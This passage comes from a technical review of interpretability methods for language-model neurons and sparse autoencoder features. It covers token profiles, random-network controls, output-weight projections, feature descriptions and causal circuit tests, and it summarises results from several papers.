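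They then scored each autoencoder feature by its average activation around these words, in a window from two tokens before the word to three after it. For feature $i$, write $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ for this average and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ for its average elsewhere. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}.$$

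$H_i$ is the entropy of the feature's average activations across the ten words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It lowers the score of features that are active around only one or two of those words.

The window is meant to favour features that are active throughout a moment of hesitation, but it can't distinguish them from word detectors. If a feature outputs 6 at the word and 0 at the other five positions, its average is 1, the same as for a feature that outputs 1 at all six. The entropy term doesn't solve this, because a feature that detects all ten words equally well has maximum entropy.

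Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They report that amplifying some of these features improved results on reasoning benchmarks.

A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the model before its training on reasoning, is more relevant here. An autoencoder was trained on that model, and its training was then continued with reasoning text, with the reasoning model, or with both. Before this further training, none of the 46 features had a close match in the autoencoder. After switching only the text, 4% had one, and after switching only the model, still none did. After switching both, 51% or 60% did, depending on which was switched first.

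This is some evidence that these features do more than detect words, because the original Llama model also processed "wait" when it received the reasoning text. But two features counted as a match only if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The comparison would therefore miss a "wait" detector that both models have if its direction differs too much between them. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can miss features whose directions rotate during training.

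They also prevented the model from writing the ten words, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words reduced it only to 48.6% on average. The ten words therefore seem to help the model reason, but this doesn't show whether a feature detects the words or the hesitation they express.

The insertion study applies to this work only indirectly. It used the same autoencoder for one of its models, but selected features by Cohen's $d$ rather than by the reasoning-word score. Of the 100 features it selected from that autoencoder, inserted tokens had a large effect on 46 with one collection of reasoning texts and 25 with the other. The study also tested for something broader than uncertainty or reflection, which is how Galichin and colleagues interpret their features. A paraphrase that removes "wait, maybe" may also remove some of the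 uncertainty, even if the argument stays the same.

Galichin and colleagues don't address the criticism in their 2026 conference version. A direct test would measure their 46 features on "wait" in sentences such as "Wait here for the bus", and on solutions that express doubt without any of the ten words.

### Controls with untrained networks

A positive result in an isolation or insertion test shows that a token activates the unit, but not that the model learned anything about the token, because units in an untrained network can also pass the test.

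Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. In one of the random versions, they kept the trained embeddings.

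A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that had activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer.

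A random network can have features that look interpretable, probably because its embeddings are random but fixed. Every " Tokyo" starts with the same vector, and two random vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 512 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.04 in magnitude. Each layer adds to the starting vector rather than replacing it, so the vectors at different occurrences of " Tokyo" can remain similar to each other and different from those of other tokens. An autoencoder can then represent " Tokyo" accurately with a single feature, which has an almost perfect token profile.

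Another control supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues took the trained model but drew a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so that two occurrences of " Tokyo" started with unrelated embeddings. The scores fell to near chance. But they leave open whether random networks preserve the sparse structure already present in text, amplify it, or create some of their own.

In the first layer of Pythia, the current token completely determines each neuron's activation even before training, so an untrained neuron's profile is exactly reproducible. But its weights are random, so the tokens at the top of the list are an arbitrary mixture. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and normally distributed inputs to the neuron, the highest input is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average by chance.

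If the embeddings are trained and only the other weights are random, even this list can look meaningful. Suppose that all embeddings are rescaled to the same length, that " Tokyo" has the highest input, and that the embeddings of " Tokyo" and " Osaka" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The expected input for " Osaka" is then about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 20th out of 50,000. A list with several Japanese cities near the top is therefore weak evidence that training gave this neuron a role.

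Token entropy helped to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed it for each feature from the texts that activated the feature most. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers as features responded to a wider range of tokens. It was generally lower in the random networks and didn't rise across layers.

Low entropy in a late layer is therefore a reason to compare a feature with those of an untrained network. It is less informative in an early layer, where trained features often respond to single tokens too. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract. The control that used a new embedding for each occurrence of a token had consistently high entropy because its features had no stable tokens to respond to.

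### Giving the token its own lookup table

Dooms and Wilhelm call an autoencoder with their lookup table a Tokenized SAE. It rebuilds the model's vector $\mathbf{x}$ at token $t$ as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{L}_t.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ contains the feature activations, the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and $\mathbf{L}_t$ is the table's entry for the current token. The features still receive the full vector, so they can still detect tokens, but doing so is less useful.

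The features that remain tend to need more context. In the test that adds earlier tokens one at a time, more features needed at least three tokens in the autoencoder with the table than in an otherwise identical one without it. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of several autoencoders without knowing which autoencoder they came from. Adding the table to a TopK autoencoder raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). They call these scores preliminary because the samples are small.

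The table can't replace features that respond to one token in only some contexts. In the layer 8 autoencoder, one feature responds to the colon between hours and minutes, as in "10:30", and another to commas inside parentheses. The table has only one entry for a comma, so it can't represent whether a parenthesis is open.

Both a token profile and an insertion test can give misleading results for such features. Suppose the comma feature outputs 6 at every comma inside parentheses and 0 elsewhere, and 5% of commas are inside parentheses. The comma then has a token mean of only 0.3 but an activation share of 100%. Inserting commas outside parentheses would leave the feature off, so the insertion test would classify it as context-dependent, even though it responds only to commas.

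## What a token profile says about a neuron's effect on the output

Isolation and insertion tests show what activates a unit, but not what the activation then does to the model's predictions. A token profile doesn't show this either. Yet it is common to go from "this neuron fires at the names of Japanese cities" to "this neuron represents Japanese cities", which is a claim about the neuron's role. It relies on four premises:

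1. The neuron's token means are highest for these names in general, and not just in one corpus.
2. The names themselves activate the neuron, rather than the texts in which they occur.
3. The neuron's output changes something later in the model.
4. The change has to do with the names. For example, it makes " Japan" more likely as a later word.

We can test the claim about token means with more text, and alter the text to test whether the names matter. The claims about the neuron's output need different evidence, because a neuron's activations don't depend on its own output weights. Replacing $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ with a random vector would not change the neuron's token profile.

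A neuron can even remove what it detects. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons in the models they studied have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities down to about −0.8. They don't claim to understand why. These neurons are active too often to be token detectors, but a token detector could have similarly opposed weights. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 5 along a " Tokyo" direction, and a neuron that detects this direction activates at 5. If the neuron's output vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.8 with that direction, the component falls from 5 to 1, ignoring layer normalization. Later layers then receive less information about " Tokyo", although " Tokyo" is at the top of the neuron's profile.

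### Output weights and promoted tokens

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives an estimate of the neuron's effect on the logit of each vocabulary item. If the neuron's activation is $a$, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the matrix's row for item $t$ and $s$ is the number by which the final layer normalization divides, the logit changes by about

$$\Delta_t \approx \frac{a}{s}\;\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}.$$

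With $a = 4$, $s = 10$ and a dot product of 2.5, the logit rises by 1, which multiplies the item's odds by 2.7 if the other logits stay the same. Computing the dot products doesn't require a corpus, so they have no sampling error.

Gurnee and colleagues ran their automated tests on these dot products as well as on activations. One neuron in GPT-2 medium promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Another suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A third promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't. Neurons that promote a specific set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, but near the end there is a sudden shift towards neurons that suppress a specific set. Five Pythia models show much the same pattern, so it isn't a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

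### The " an" neuron

In GPT-2 large, the output weights of neuron 892 in layer 31 have a higher dot product with " an" than with any other token. When a prompt about climbing an apple tree ends with " picked", the model gives " an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", " a" becomes the top prediction. Copying just this neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restores 50% of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Copying the whole layer's activations restores 49%, so the layer's other neurons have no net effect.

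The current token is " picked" in both prompts, so a token profile would average the two activations. Suppose the neuron outputs 5 just before " an" and 0 elsewhere. If " an" follows 6% of occurrences of " such", 1% of occurrences of " of" and no occurrence of " an" itself, the means for these tokens are 0.3, 0.05 and 0. The profile then lists words that can come before " an", with " an", the token the neuron promotes, at the bottom.

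Grouping the activations by the next token would put " an" at the top. But the next token isn't in the model's input, so the neuron can only respond to signs that " an" is likely. In a test on about 10 million tokens, " an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. So the neuron may activate weakly or not at all at many positions just before " an".

### Neurons that suppress the likely next token

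Grouping by the next token can also suggest the wrong sign for a neuron's effect. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. For instance, a neuron that suppresses years is more likely to be active just before "1970". Years would top its next-token profile, so a reader would probably conclude that the neuron predicts them. A profile by current token might list words that often precede years, such as " since".

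The neuron's effect is the opposite of what either list suggests. If the other neurons have brought the probability of a year to 60%, and this one lowers the logits of all years by 0.5, the probability falls to 48%. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them. The activation pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which earlier layers make the probability of years too high and the suppression neurons lower it.

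### What the direct estimate misses

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix works best in the last layers. A vector that a neuron adds in layer 2 also goes into every later attention head and MLP, and their responses can outweigh its direct effect on the logits. The product can also mislead in early layers because the residual stream there still mostly describes the current token. If a unigram neuron in GPT-2 adds something close to the " Tokyo" embedding, the product makes it look as if the neuron predicts " Tokyo" as the next word, when it might only be adding information about the word already there.

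Entropy neurons hardly affect individual tokens. One of them, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, has very large weights, but its dot products vary less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues set its activation to increasingly high values. This raised $s$, which the direct estimate treats as constant, and made the predictions less certain, but hardly changed the ranking of the correct token.

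Other neurons act on attention. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the start marker and therefore less to everything else. For the median head in this model, the marker's contribution is 19.4 times smaller than the average contribution of other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the marker has almost no effect. A list of the tokens a neuron promotes would not describe this effect on attention.

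### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence about a unit. A language model wrote a description from each:

- **Activating text**, mostly the passages at which the unit is most active.
- **Projected tokens**, the 50 highest and 50 lowest items when one multiplies the unit's output vector by the unembedding matrix.
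- **Changed tokens**, the items whose logits change most when the experimenter sets the unit to a high value. Unlike the projection, this includes effects that pass through later layers.

They tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of generated text, one with this unit amplified and two with other units amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

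| Source of the description | Input test, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| Projected tokens | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Changed tokens | 74.0% | 54.9% |

The columns come from different models and units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Guessing would pass the output test a third of the time, and an empty description of a neuron would pass the input test about half the time. The input test is also lenient because it counts any difference in the right direction as a pass. Still, for all the models and unit types that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, activating text was better for predicting what triggers a unit, and output tokens were better for predicting its effect. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

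A token profile also describes a neuron by its inputs, and it contains less information than the activating passages because it leaves out the context. It would probably predict the neuron's effect on the output no better than those passages do.

One feature in the study is active in text about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Together, these two descriptions suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar, in 23 the output description was a more general version of the other, in 23 they complemented each other as in the war example, and in 13 they had no clear relation. These features had all passed both tests, so the share of unrelated descriptions may be higher among features in general.

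Output tokens can also help find inputs that activate units with no token profile, meaning those that never activated in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 autoencoders, using the features' output tokens and descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. For 73% of the features that activated, a start marker and one token were enough. However, each feature was tested on about 1,600 prompts, so some may have activated for reasons unrelated to the output tokens.

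### Causal tests of GPT-4's explanations

The explanations that Bills and colleagues published for GPT-2 XL in 2023 also came from activating text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of them, all from the best-scoring 0.6%. Even in this group, only 64% of the words and phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of those that activated it fit the explanation. The neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Any activation above zero counted, so some of these errors may be weak responses that hardly matter.

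The original scores did not reflect such errors because they were based on only ten passages per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might respond to "2000" but not "2001", while its explanation mentions both years. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random passages does. The explanation can therefore get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

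Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons mattered to the model's answers. The method, an interchange intervention, works as follows for years:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace those neurons' activations with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001, as it should if the neurons carry the year.

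The tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most of them, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though they had more effect on numbers.

Neurons chosen by their activations did much better on every task. Huang and colleagues picked neurons that were highly active on the relevant tokens and less active on other tokens in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This is encouraging for token means, because the selection used similar information. But the selection also benefited from using tokens from the test itself, and 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

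These results are for GPT-2 XL and explanations from 2023. Later pipelines generate several descriptions per neuron and keep the one that best predicts its activations. This selection should reduce errors about what triggers the neuron, but it doesn't test the neuron's effect on the output.

### Gated neurons with several functions

A gated neuron promotes the tokens that its output vector points towards when its activation is positive, and suppresses them when its activation is negative.

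Gerstner and Schütze describe neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector points towards "again" and similar tokens, while both input vectors point away from them. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and looked at each combination of signs separately.

At 67.7% of positions, the gate product is positive and the other product is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron suppresses "again". The strongest of these, down to −5.12, tend to come before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". At 17.3% of positions, both products are negative, so the activation is positive and the neuron promotes "again". The strongest of these often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once". When both products are positive, activations reach 3.48, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in them.

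The activations that explain the output vector never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would not include them. They are small because the activation function, Swish, never falls below −0.28. When the gate product is negative, even an activation of 1.58 requires the other product to be −5.7 or lower.

A token mean can also hide a neuron's different functions. Suppose a neuron promotes "again" when its activation is positive and suppresses it when its activation is negative. If the activation is 1.5 on the 30% of occurrences of " once" that come before "again" and −1 on the rest, the token mean is −0.25. The neuron would appear to suppress "again" after " once", even though it promotes "again" whenever that word comes next. Separate means for each sign combination would show both functions.

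### Splitting a neuron's weights

If a neuron has several functions, a single list of promoted tokens may mix them up just as a token profile does. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector into several directions, which they call vocabulary channels. For a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, the method searches for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that minimizes

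$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \text{Kurt}(\mathbf{z})\bigr) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}),$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ contains the dot products of $\mathbf{v}$ with every item's unembedding vector. The kurtosis is high if a few items stand out from the rest, and the cosine term keeps $\mathbf{v}$ close to the original weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The method then excludes the items that stood out and searches again, 50 times in total.

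The search needs no text and works for both input and output weights. For input weights, a language model described each channel and wrote examples that should activate the neuron. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the descriptions passed a statistical version of the input test, compared with 33% to 49% for a similar method that uses autoencoder features and 17% to 25% for random descriptions.

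Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the weights. On the input side, this brought the neuron's activation close to zero for texts that matched the channel and left it nearly unchanged for others. This result partly follows from the method, because a text counted as matching a channel if its vector had the largest dot product with that channel, and removing the channel subtracts a multiple of that dot product. The output side provides a more independent check, in which the researchers had the model turn the neuron's output vector into words. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent. This shows that the channels separate the content of the output vector, but not that the model uses each one in ordinary text.

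For moderate activations (passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), a judge preferred the combined channel description to one from an optimized activation-based pipeline in 63% to 69% of comparisons. For the top 100 passages, the combined description nearly tied with one from a simpler method that uses both activating text and projected tokens. The channel descriptions also drew on activating text, so only the weight-splitting step works without a corpus.

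### Neurons in circuits

A circuit is a set of units that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the neurons with the largest contributions and replaced all other MLP activations with their averages. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position, preserved nearly all of the difference. Circuits of autoencoder features needed at least as many units to reach the same accuracy.

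Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They manually selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

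Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a large effect on its own. Its automatically generated description is about the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values between 0 and 2 in 50 questions about state capitals, and in most of the questions some multiplier changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such an effect in GPT-2 XL, although the " an" neuron in GPT-2 large comes close.

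Even if " is" ranked first in this neuron's token profile, the profile would not show that the neuron helps determine the choice between "Austin" and "Texas". The experiment shows that it does so for one type of question, and the neuron may have other functions elsewhere.
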